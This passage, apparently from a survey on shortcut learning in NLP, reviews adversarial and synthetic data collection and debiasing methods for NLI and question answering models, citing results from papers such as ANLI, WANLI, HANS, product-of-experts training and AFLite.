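The questions written against BiDAF, the weakest of the three models, made the best training set overall. Training on them helped almost as much on the questions hardest for RoBERTa as training on questions written to fool RoBERTa, and it lowered the SQuAD score by only 2.8 points, compared with 10.7 for the RoBERTa set. The gains on DROP are less impressive than they look because DROP's question writers also had BiDAF in the loop. On Natural Questions, which was collected without a model in the loop, the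 effect ranged from a gain of 4.1 points to a loss of 1.2.

Training on both kinds of question together avoided the loss on SQuAD. When Bartolo and colleagues added the questions written against RoBERTa to the full SQuAD training set, RoBERTa's score on the test set of such questions rose from 26.7 to 45.9, and its SQuAD score stayed at about 86. BiDAF learned almost nothing from adversarial questions. When trained on questions written against it, BiDAF scored 11.6 on new questions of that kind, compared with 15.7 when trained on ordinary questions.

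The SQuAD questions came from an earlier project with different workers, so the model in the loop wasn't the only difference between the training sets. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 741 question writers to try to fool BERT, try to fool ELECTRA, or write questions with no model present. All of them worked from the same pool of Wikipedia passages.

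From the BERT and no-model groups, the researchers built three training sets of 11,330 questions, with the same number of questions for each passage. The first had only questions that had fooled BERT, the second had a random selection of all questions written to fool it, successful or not, and the third had ordinary questions. Comparing the three sets separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of keeping only the questions that succeed.

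The table averages exact-match scores over Bartolo and colleagues' three adversarial test sets, and over twelve other question answering datasets.

| Model | Training questions | Three adversarial sets | Twelve other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | fooled BERT | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | random adversarial | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | fooled BERT | 32.8 | 38.0 |
| RoBERTa | random adversarial | 33.5 | 42.6 |
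| RoBERTa | ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |

Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions greatly improved its results on adversarial tests but worsened them on the twelve other test sets. Most of the harm came from keeping only the questions that had fooled the model, since training on a random selection gave scores within 1.3 points of those from ordinary questions on the twelve sets. BERT did better on nine of the twelve after training on ordinary questions than on adversarial ones.

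Adding the questions that had fooled BERT to an existing set of 23,100 did not fully solve the problem. RoBERTa averaged 46.6 on the twelve sets after training on the existing questions alone, 42.2 with those questions added, and 47.7 with ordinary questions added instead.

The harm probably comes from the kinds of questions the writers learned to avoid. In development sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Writers seem to have asked about dates less often after noticing that BERT handled them well, so the training data made from questions that fooled BERT had few examples of an ordinary kind of question.

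### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Writers might cover more kinds of question if the model kept improving and the tricks that fooled earlier versions stopped working. Testing this on a whole dataset would take years, so Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) limited the task to ten paragraphs from old books and two labels, entailed and not entailed, in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*.

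One study collected NLI data over 20 rounds in three ways. Some workers wrote hypotheses without a model, some tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and some tried to fool a RoBERTa model that was retrained after every round. Each method produced 11,000 hypotheses. After other workers checked the labels, 7,684 remained from the method without a model and 6,911 from the one with the retrained model.

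Researchers wrote the test set, about 1,000 new hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs, with no model in the loop. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. By round 20, the data collected against the retrained model gave 84.4% accuracy, with 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. This implies about 79% accuracy for ordinary data. People scored 93.2%.

ALBERT, another pretrained encoder, also did better with the data collected against the retrained RoBERTa, though its gain was smaller than RoBERTa's. It scored 85.8% with that data and 83.1% with ordinary data.

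The results from the early rounds agree with those of the randomised study, which collected only one round. The later rounds suggest that adversarial collection takes multiple rounds to produce varied examples. Hypotheses written against the retrained model contained more distinct word pairs than ordinary ones (25,600 against 23,300, in samples of equal size). Their labels were also harder to predict from the hypothesis alone, with RoBERTa scoring 69.7%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary hypotheses.

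However, none of the three training sets improved accuracy on HANS or the mismatched half of MultiNLI. Seven hundred examples per paragraph made RoBERTa better at judging statements about those paragraphs, but not about other text. Wallace and colleagues hope that repeating the process on many more paragraphs would make models better more generally, but their experiment could not test this.

### The dispute over revised pairs

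Revising an example to fit a new label should teach a model which words matter, because the rest of the text stays the same. Kaushik and colleagues found that training BERT on their revised SNLI pairs improved its accuracy on other revised pairs, even when the training sets were the same size. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Original pairs | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
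|---|---|---|---|
| 8,300 SNLI pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 pairs, original and revised | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| All of SNLI | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

Training on the small mixed set gave better results on revised premises than training on all of SNLI. The mixed set also contained fewer cues in the hypothesis. A hypothesis-only BiLSTM scored 69% after training on SNLI and 44% when retrained on the mixed set.

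In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) tested whether this advantage extends to examples that nobody had revised. They trained RoBERTa-base separately on the same 8,300 pairs and on random SNLI samples of that size. Training on the revised pairs gave no advantage on MultiNLI. On the negation stress test, it gave worse results than training on the SNLI samples, or even on the 1,700 original pairs alone.

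Examples made by small edits repeat most of the original text, which is one reason models may learn less from them. The mixed set has 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in an SNLI sample of equal size.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer a deeper explanation. Suppose the label y is either 1 or −1, and an edit changes the label but leaves some feature x, such as the word "two", as it was. The pair's contribution to the correlation between x and the label is

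x × y + x × (−y) = 0

If a feature stays the same in both examples of every pair while the label changes, a linear model gives that feature no weight. Revising examples is meant to have this effect on misleading cues, but it has the same effect on valid features that the editor had no reason to change. If workers change "eating" to "drinking" and never change the number of children, the model learns that the number doesn't matter. Joshi and He prove that, in a simple linear model, editing too few of the valid features can be worse than not editing at all.

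They then sorted the revised SNLI pairs by kind of edit and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples at a time. RoBERTa scored 79.3% on other insertions after training on edits that inserted words, and 74.9% after training on plain SNLI. On edits involving negation, the scores were 55.0% and 69.3%. With the training size fixed, mixing in more kinds of edit raised accuracy on MultiNLI.

Their results for BoolQ, the yes/no question set, are more encouraging. Training on edits that replaced words beat ordinary training on all five kinds of edit tested. Only 683 of the 9,427 training examples were edits, so the rest may have kept the model from ignoring features that the edits didn't change.

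Joshi and He also found that the revised SNLI pairs strengthen two familiar shortcuts, which link word overlap with entailment and negation with contradiction. Workers asked for a small change of meaning often add "not", which would explain the poor result on the negation test.

### Imitating human attacks

If human attacks are useful but scarce, a model might be able to supply more. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned T5, a text-generating model, on ANLI's round 1 examples to write a hypothesis for a given premise and label. In a second version, a small classifier adjusted each word choice to keep the text consistent with the label. The output often recombined old attacks. For example, the model combined round 1 text about Nassau County's growing population and a resort at Crystal Mountain to produce "Crystal Mountain population increased from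 2010 to 2016."

BERT-large trained on round 1's human examples scored 44.1%, 32.5% and 29.4% on the three rounds. Adding synthetic imitations of human examples raised these scores to 50.1%, 43.4% and 40.2%. The 10.8-point gain on round 3 is larger than the gain BERT got from adding round 2's 45,460 human examples in Nie and colleagues' experiment. Synthetic attacks that didn't imitate human ones made the model less robust.

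The improvement may not all come from better inference. A RoBERTa trained only on ANLI's hypotheses scored 42.6% on round 2, so a generator that imitates ANLI's writers could also be passing on writing habits that reveal the label. The test examples also haven't changed since 2019, and nobody asked people to write new attacks against the retrained model, although the method is meant to defend against such attacks.

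*Seirênes* trains one model both to write misleading hints and to resist them, so the hints have to change as the model gets better at solving problems.

### WANLI

For *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write examples and people judge them. They started from MultiNLI and a RoBERTa-large model trained on it.

1. They found the quarter of MultiNLI's examples on which RoBERTa's confidence in the right label had varied most during training. For each of these, they found the four examples with the same label that RoBERTa represented most similarly. Such groups often share a pattern of reasoning, such as moving from a percentage to its complement.
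2. They put each group of five in a prompt and had GPT-3 write five new examples like them. From a pair about a 5 per cent chance that a part is free of defects, it produced the premise "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and the hypothesis "99 percent of the seats were occupied."
3. They discarded malformed examples and then kept the ones that RoBERTa was least settled about, leaving half of what GPT-3 had written.
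4. Two crowd workers labelled each remaining example and could correct or reject it. This left 107,885 examples, of which 3.5% had been revised.

The third step needs a measure that works without a label. Let pₑ(y | x) be the probability that RoBERTa gave label y for example x after training pass e. The score is

σ(x) = maxᵧ SD(pₑ(y | x))

where SD is the standard deviation over training passes. If the probability of entailment alternated between 0.2 and 0.8, its standard deviation would be 0.3, and the example would probably stay. If it was 0.9 every time and the other labels were equally steady, the score would be zero.

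The table gives the percentage accuracy of RoBERTa-large after training on different sets. In the rows marked "part replaced", the new examples replaced random MultiNLI examples, so the total stayed at 393,000. Tailor is a program that rewrites SNLI hypotheses to share more words with their premises.

| Training data | Examples | HANS | ANLI | Linguists' diagnostic set | Winograd schemas as NLI |
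|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 393,000 | 78.1 | 32.4 | 68.5 | 56.1 |
| MultiNLI and Tailor | 485,000 | 79.0 | 32.9 | 67.8 | 56.2 |
| MultiNLI, part replaced by ANLI | 393,000 | 79.9 | 54.6 | 67.8 | 60.5 |
| MultiNLI, part replaced by WANLI | 393,000 | 83.1 | 36.5 | 71.0 | 61.9 |
| WANLI | 103,000 | 89.3 | 41.1 | 72.7 | 67.3 |

A model trained on WANLI alone outperformed one trained on MultiNLI on all eight outside test sets, with about a quarter as many examples. Training on WANLI added 11 points on HANS, although its examples target no particular heuristic, while Tailor's examples, which target word overlap directly, added less than a point. HANS scores vary between training runs, but the WANLI model is unlikely to have done better on eight different tests by chance. Its HANS score also implies that it got at least 78.6% of the non-entailed pairs right.

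Adding MultiNLI to WANLI made the model worse, lowering its HANS score from 89.3% to 82.0%. Liu and colleagues suggest that many easy examples can dilute the useful ones. They couldn't afford to rebuild the dataset leaving out one step at a time, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit comes from the choice of examples, the variety of GPT-3's output or the human review.

WANLI has artifacts of its own, including the words "not" and "no" and less obvious ones such as "second". But a fastText classifier given only the hypothesis scored 41.6% on it, compared with 49.6% on a MultiNLI sample of equal size. GPT-3 was also poor at writing contradictions, which make up only 15% of the dataset.

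Liu and colleagues note that Bartolo and others published two similar methods for question answering in 2021. One generates adversarial questions automatically, and in the other a model drafts questions for people to revise.

### Synthetic data without human review

Generating examples without people would save most of the cost, but a model trained on MultiNLI might reproduce the dataset's shortcuts in a stronger form. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) expected training on such data to raise scores on MultiNLI and lower them on HANS. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 7B to generate MultiNLI-style examples and other copies to classify them. They first trained the classifiers on anywhere from none to nearly all of MultiNLI, then on up to 73,080 more examples, either synthetic or real.

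Synthetic examples worked about as well as real ones on MultiNLI, at least in large numbers. On HANS, real examples usually helped more or hurt less. But the predicted combination of higher MultiNLI scores and lower HANS scores appeared clearly for only one of the six starting points.

Word overlap counts help explain why the damage was limited. In 26,554 of the synthetic examples, every word of the hypothesis appeared in the premise, and 92% of these were entailments, compared with 90% of such examples in the real data. This overlap was more than twice as common in the synthetic set, but it predicted the label only slightly better. When Zhang and Pavlick deliberately selected synthetic examples in which overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on HANS's non-entailed overlap pairs fell towards zero. Synthetic data can therefore cause this damage, but this generator didn't strengthen the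 link between overlap and entailment enough to do so consistently.

These results don't contradict WANLI's. Zhang and Pavlick's generator imitated all of MultiNLI, without selecting difficult examples or using human labels. Llama 2 7B is also far weaker than current models, which may write more varied examples or repeat different patterns.

### Equal numbers and equal cost

Most of these comparisons controlled the number of examples, but few controlled what the examples cost.

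| Comparison | Equal number of examples? | What the challenge-style data required |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI in place of part of SNLI and MultiNLI | yes | repeated tries, bonuses and checks of apparent errors |
| Adversarial questions and SQuAD questions | yes, about the same passages | about 75 cents per question in total |
| Randomised study | yes, about the same passages | the same base pay, plus a bonus for fooling the model |
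| Twenty rounds | yes, before label checks | about twice the cost per example |
| Revised pairs and SNLI | yes | about the same time per example, by one estimate |
| Imitated attacks added to ANLI | no | a generator trained on existing attacks |
| WANLI in place of part of MultiNLI | yes | GPT-3 and two reviewers per example |
| Synthetic and real MultiNLI | yes | a fine-tuned generator and no reviewers |

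Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000, including training and checks, on 36,000 questions, or about 75 cents each. If adversarial data costs twice as much as ordinary data, ten of Wallace and colleagues' adversarial rounds would cost as much as twenty ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial data better value, because accuracy with ordinary data soon levelled off.

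Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal controlled for both dataset size and cost in a 2020 study of BoolQ, which Huang and colleagues summarise. Ordinary questions trained better models than an equal mixture of original and revised ones. Revising questions was worthwhile only if it was much cheaper than writing new ones.

The price difference is largest when a project keeps only the questions that fool a model. In the randomised study, writers earned 15 cents per question and another 15 cents for each one that fooled the model. The group working against BERT wrote about 50,000 questions, and the final data included 13,590 successes, so each success cost roughly 70 cents in writers' pay. Keeping every question would have cost about 19 cents each, and models trained on a random selection of them did better on both kinds of test than models trained only on the successes.

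## Training against shortcuts without new examples

MultiNLI contains 261 pairs that contradict the word overlap shortcut, too few to have much effect in ordinary training. A developer who can't pay for new examples can instead change the training to increase the influence of these pairs relative to the thousands that the shortcut labels correctly.

### Product of experts

Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used two models to train against shortcuts. They first trained a weak model that could use the shortcut and little else. For word overlap, this was a simple classifier that was given only five measures of how closely the words of the two sentences match. For cues in the hypothesis, a hypothesis-only model can serve as the weak model.

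The main model then trains on the same examples, but the loss (the penalty for a wrong or unsure answer) depends on both models' predictions combined. Training adjusts only the main model, which then works alone at test time. The simplest way to combine the predictions is a product of experts. If the main model gives label j the probability pⱼ and the weak model gives it bⱼ, the combined probability is

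p̂ⱼ = pⱼbⱼ / Σₖ pₖbₖ

where the sum runs over all the labels. The loss is −ln p̂ for the correct label.

A hypothesis can take all its words from the premise without being entailed by it. "Angry tourists helped the lawyer" entails "Tourists helped the lawyer", but "The doctors visited the lawyer" is neutral towards "The lawyer visited the doctors". The weak model uses only word overlap, so it might give both pairs probabilities of 0.8 for entailment, 0.1 for neutral and 0.1 for contradiction. Early in training, the main model might give both pairs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Multiplying the two models' probabilities for each label gives 0.40, 0.03 and 0.02, and dividing these by their sum gives 0.89, 0.07 and 0.04.

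| Pair | Correct label | Loss for the main model alone | Loss for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists | entailment | −ln 0.5 = 0.69 | −ln 0.889 = 0.12 |
| Doctors | neutral | −ln 0.3 = 1.20 | −ln 0.067 = 2.71 |

Each example pushes up the main model's score for the correct label in proportion to 1 − p̂. The doctors pair pushes 1.4 times as hard as the tourists pair in ordinary training (0.7 against 0.5), and 8.4 times as hard with the product (0.93 against 0.11). The combination favours neutral over entailment only if the main model rates neutral more than eight times as likely as entailment. If the weak model rates all the labels equally, the product changes nothing.

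The formula assumes that, once the label is known, the shortcut's features give no information about the rest of the example. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding two marks to MultiNLI hypotheses. One was a code that usually gave away the label, and the other showed when that code was random. On examples where the code was random, the main model learned to cancel out the weak model's guess. It assigned an average probability of 22.5% to the label the code indicated, compared with the 33% expected of an unbiased model.

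Their remedy, the learned-mixin, multiplies log bⱼ by a number that the main model computes for each example, so that the weak model can have little or no effect when the shortcut is unreliable. This raised accuracy from 71.9% to 75.8%, compared with 63.2% for ordinary training. On real data, though, the number often fell close to zero, which amounts to ordinary training. Another version adds a penalty to prevent this, but researchers have to choose the penalty's strength.

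### Reweighting and softer targets

Example reweighting is simpler. It multiplies each example's ordinary loss by one minus the weak model's probability for the correct label. The tourists pair gets a weight of 0.2 and the doctors pair 0.9.

Reweighting works only if the weights differ between examples. In another of Clark and colleagues' tests, the code ruled out one label but didn't distinguish the other two. The weak model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% on almost every example, so the weights were nearly equal. Reweighting scored 70.4%, compared with 77.3% for the product and 68.1% for ordinary training.

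Both methods also waste data, because the main model learns little from examples that the shortcut solves. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) proposed confidence regularization, which keeps every example but trains the model to be less certain on the suspect ones. They first train an ordinary BERT as a teacher. They then raise each of its probabilities to the power 1 − β, where β is the weak model's probability for the correct label, rescale the results to add up to one, and train the main model to match them. If the teacher gives the correct label 0.9 and the others 0.05 each, the target for the correct label falls to 0.47 for the tourists pair (β = 0.8) but only to 0.87 for the doctors pair (β = 0.1).

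### Finding the shortcut automatically

The methods described so far require knowing the shortcut before building the weak model. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* (2020), Utama and colleagues removed this requirement by training a copy of BERT on only 2,000 MultiNLI examples, making three passes over them. They had seen BERT learn an artificial code early in training and expected it to learn real shortcuts early too. Their weak copies scored much higher on examples that word overlap solves (79% to 85%) than on the others (56% to 59%), and cues in the hypothesis produced a similar gap.

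In *Learning from others' mistakes*, Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) used all the training data to train a much smaller model, TinyBERT, which has 4 million parameters compared with BERT-base's 110 million. On HANS, it classified 99.8% of the entailed pairs correctly but only 0.4% of the non-entailed pairs. Sanh and colleagues then read 1,000 training examples that the model had got wrong with high confidence. In 43% of them, it had predicted contradiction when the hypothesis contained a negation, and in another 43%, it had predicted entailment when the two sentences shared at least five words. The model had learned both shortcuts without the researchers specifying either one.

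The weak model must not be too capable. When Sanh and colleagues used one with 41 million parameters, the main model correctly classified 97% of HANS's non-entailed pairs, but only 3% of its entailed pairs and 28% of MultiNLI examples. A more capable weak model solves many examples by valid means as well as by shortcuts, and the main model then gets little training signal from either kind.

### Gains and losses

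The table compares each method with ordinary training of the same main model, which is BERT-base except in the two rows marked BiDAF. SQuAD and AddSent scores are F1, and the rest are accuracy in per cent. "Hard" is the matched Hard subset of MultiNLI.

| Method | Weak model | Source | Challenge test | Ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | word overlap | Clark and colleagues | HANS: 62.4 → 67.9 | 84.2 → 83.0 |
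| Reweighting | word overlap | Clark and colleagues | HANS: 62.4 → 69.2 | 84.2 → 83.5 |
| Confidence regularization | word overlap | Utama and colleagues | HANS: 61.1 → 69.1 | 84.3 → 84.3 |
| Product | BERT, 2,000 examples | Utama and colleagues | HANS: 61.5 → 68.5 | 84.5 → 80.7 |
| Product | TinyBERT | Sanh and colleagues | HANS: 62.4 → 68.8 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Product | hypothesis only | Utama and colleagues | Hard: 76.8 → 79.8 | 84.3 → 83.5 |
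| Confidence regularization | hypothesis only | Utama and colleagues | Hard: 76.8 → 78.3 | 84.3 → 84.6 |
| Product | TinyBERT | Sanh and colleagues | Hard: 77.0 → 76.5 | 84.5 → 81.4 |
| Product (BiDAF) | sentence matching | Clark and colleagues | AddSent: 42.5 → 47.2 | 80.6 → 78.6 |
| Learned-mixin with penalty (BiDAF) | sentence matching | Clark and colleagues | AddSent: 42.5 → 51.8 | 80.6 → 75.9 |
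| Product | TinyBERT | Sanh and colleagues | AddSent: 54.0 → 54.9 | 88.7 → 83.1 |

The improvements are modest. The 2022 survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding* noted that BERT-base models trained in these ways consistently scored below 70% on HANS, where guessing gets 50%.

The overall scores also combine a gain on one label with a loss on the other. Sanh and colleagues' product-of-experts model raised accuracy on the non-entailed pairs from 27% to 56% but lowered it on the entailed pairs from 98% to 81%. The 17-point loss offset more than half of the 29-point gain.

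Adding examples helped far more on AddSent. Training on Wang and Bansal's varied distractors had raised a similar model's score by more than 30 points. But Wang and Bansal knew what the distractors would look like, an advantage that a developer facing an unknown weakness lacks.

Some drop in accuracy on the ordinary test is expected, because the shortcut usually gives the right answer there. In *Mind the Trade-off*, most of the product's drop came from examples that the weak model could solve. Putting the weak model back at test time restored the accuracy on MultiNLI, but the score on HANS became poor again. Sanh and colleagues compromised by adding some of the ordinary training loss to the product's training loss, which gave 83.3% on MultiNLI and 67.9% on HANS. The same mixture scored higher than the product alone on AddSent (56.8) and SQuAD (86.5).

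The main model may still encode the shortcut. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, measured how easily a simple classifier could read known shortcuts off a model's internal representations. Shortcuts were easier to read off when the training pushed harder against them. This is plausible because a model has to detect word overlap to correct for it.

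### Removing the easy examples

A more drastic option is to delete the examples that a shortcut might solve. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), using AFLite, the program that Phang and colleagues later applied to test sets.

"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" fine-tuned RoBERTa on a tenth of SNLI's training data, set that tenth aside, and used the model to represent each remaining example as a vector. AFLite trained weak classifiers on these vectors, each using a random part of the remaining examples, and had each classifier predict labels for the others. It deleted the examples that classifiers most often labelled correctly without having trained on them. It then repeated the process until too few examples passed a chosen threshold for how often they were labelled correctly, or until the dataset reached its minimum size.

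This reduced SNLI from 550,000 training examples to 182,000. The table gives RoBERTa-large's accuracy in per cent on HANS's non-entailed pairs.

| Training data | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

Training on the filtered set gave better results than training on the full one, with a third of the data. But Le Bras and colleagues give no scores for the entailed pairs, so some of the gain may come from models answering "entailment" less often. The filtered data made almost no difference on the stress tests. On ANLI, when the models also trained on each round's examples, it raised accuracy from 58.5% to 65.1% on round 1 and by 1 to 3 points on the later rounds.

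Filtering also removes good examples. Le Bras and colleagues used AFLite to make a stricter version of SNLI with 92,000 training examples, and filtered the development set the same way. This lowered human accuracy on the development set from 88.1% to 77.8%, so AFLite had removed many pairs that were merely easy and kept a larger share of doubtful ones. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92.6% to 62.6%. These figures come from a harder test, so they don't measure how much filtering lowers accuracy on ordinary SNLI. Some cues also remained, since a RoBERTa model given only the hypothesis still scored 48.5%.

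### Methods tuned on the challenge test

The main objection to these methods is that researchers often designed them with the challenge test in view. Clark and colleagues' better weak model for SQuAD ignores pronouns and numbers when it matches sentences to the question, because AddSent's distractors never contain the question's pronouns or numbers. They also chose the penalty's strength by looking at test scores, which they acknowledge is an important caveat. The 9-point gain on AddSent depends on both choices.

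*On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) found serious flaws in how such methods had been evaluated on a test of questions about images. The test was designed so that answers common in training were rare in the test. Most published methods relied on their designers knowing this, and almost all used the test set to choose between versions of a model. The paper's own baseline, which guessed at random but favoured answers that were rare in training, beat the best published systems on some types of question.

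HANS offers some protection against models that simply reverse the overlap heuristic, because they get the entailed half of its pairs wrong. Reporting only the non-entailed pairs removes that protection.

*Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases* provides the best evidence that these gains don't come only from overfitting to HANS. Utama and colleagues chose every setting from the training data and used HANS only for the final test, yet gained about as much as methods built around word overlap. They also tested their confidence-regularized models on four other NLI datasets. The model trained against word overlap improved on two and got slightly worse on two, while the model trained against shortcuts identified automatically improved on all four. The average gain was only 1.1 points, so the results are weak evidence that the models became much better at inference.

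These methods can also have little effect when the training data contains few shortcuts to correct. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020) trained question answering systems on NewsQA, where only 1% of examples contained all the shortcuts under study, and its methods changed scores by half a point or less.

### Use with large language models

Users can fine-tune a closed model only through the company's interface, which doesn't allow changes to the loss. This rules out product of experts and related methods. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, therefore changed only which examples the model trained on.

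Their baseline results may matter more than their remedies, because the surest way to keep Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini from using SNLI's shortcuts was to skip fine-tuning on SNLI. Fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 82.4% to 92.6% on SNLI, but lowered its average on six harder test sets, including ANLI and WANLI, from 76.9% to 65.9%. GPT-4o-mini's average on the harder sets fell from 64.8% to 59.6%. Both still did far better than DeBERTa-large, which averaged 48.4% on those sets after training on all of SNLI.

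If fine-tuning is necessary, choosing the examples carefully helps a little. Replacing up to 15% of the training set with the examples GPT-4o-mini was least certain about raised its average on the harder sets by 1.5 points. Using examples it got wrong, which is similar to reweighting, didn't help. Stacey and colleagues disagreed with the labels of 54% of these misclassified examples, compared with 4% of ordinary SNLI examples. When a strong model gets a training example wrong, the annotators' label is often wrong, so a method that emphasizes such examples can teach the model errors.

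Stacey and colleagues think BERT-sized encoders are no longer suitable baselines for this research, but work on them continues. *DBR* (2025) discourages these encoders from relying on shortcut words. *UNMASK* has a language model propose shortcuts as short programs, such as a check for a certain word. It keeps the shortcuts that predict a label, then removes each one from examples without changing their meaning and checks whether the classifier still gives the same answer. BERT used nine of ten candidate shortcuts and RoBERTa used six. Correcting for these shortcuts raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.6 points.

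There is less work on large language models, and it mostly uses other techniques. *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results on HANS than plain fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) finds that existing corrections generally help, but that models still do poorly when one example contains five misleading cues.

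The same problem now comes up outside NLI. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, address reward models, which score a language model's answers during training and may favour long or flattering ones. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) deals with models that learn a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, and then misbehave on unrelated topics. Its method searches the weight changes from an ordinary round of fine-tuning for the unwanted factor, then repeats the fine-tuning while blocking any new reliance on it. Like Utama's and Sanh's methods, it doesn't require the shortcut to be identified in advance, but it doesn't use a weak model.
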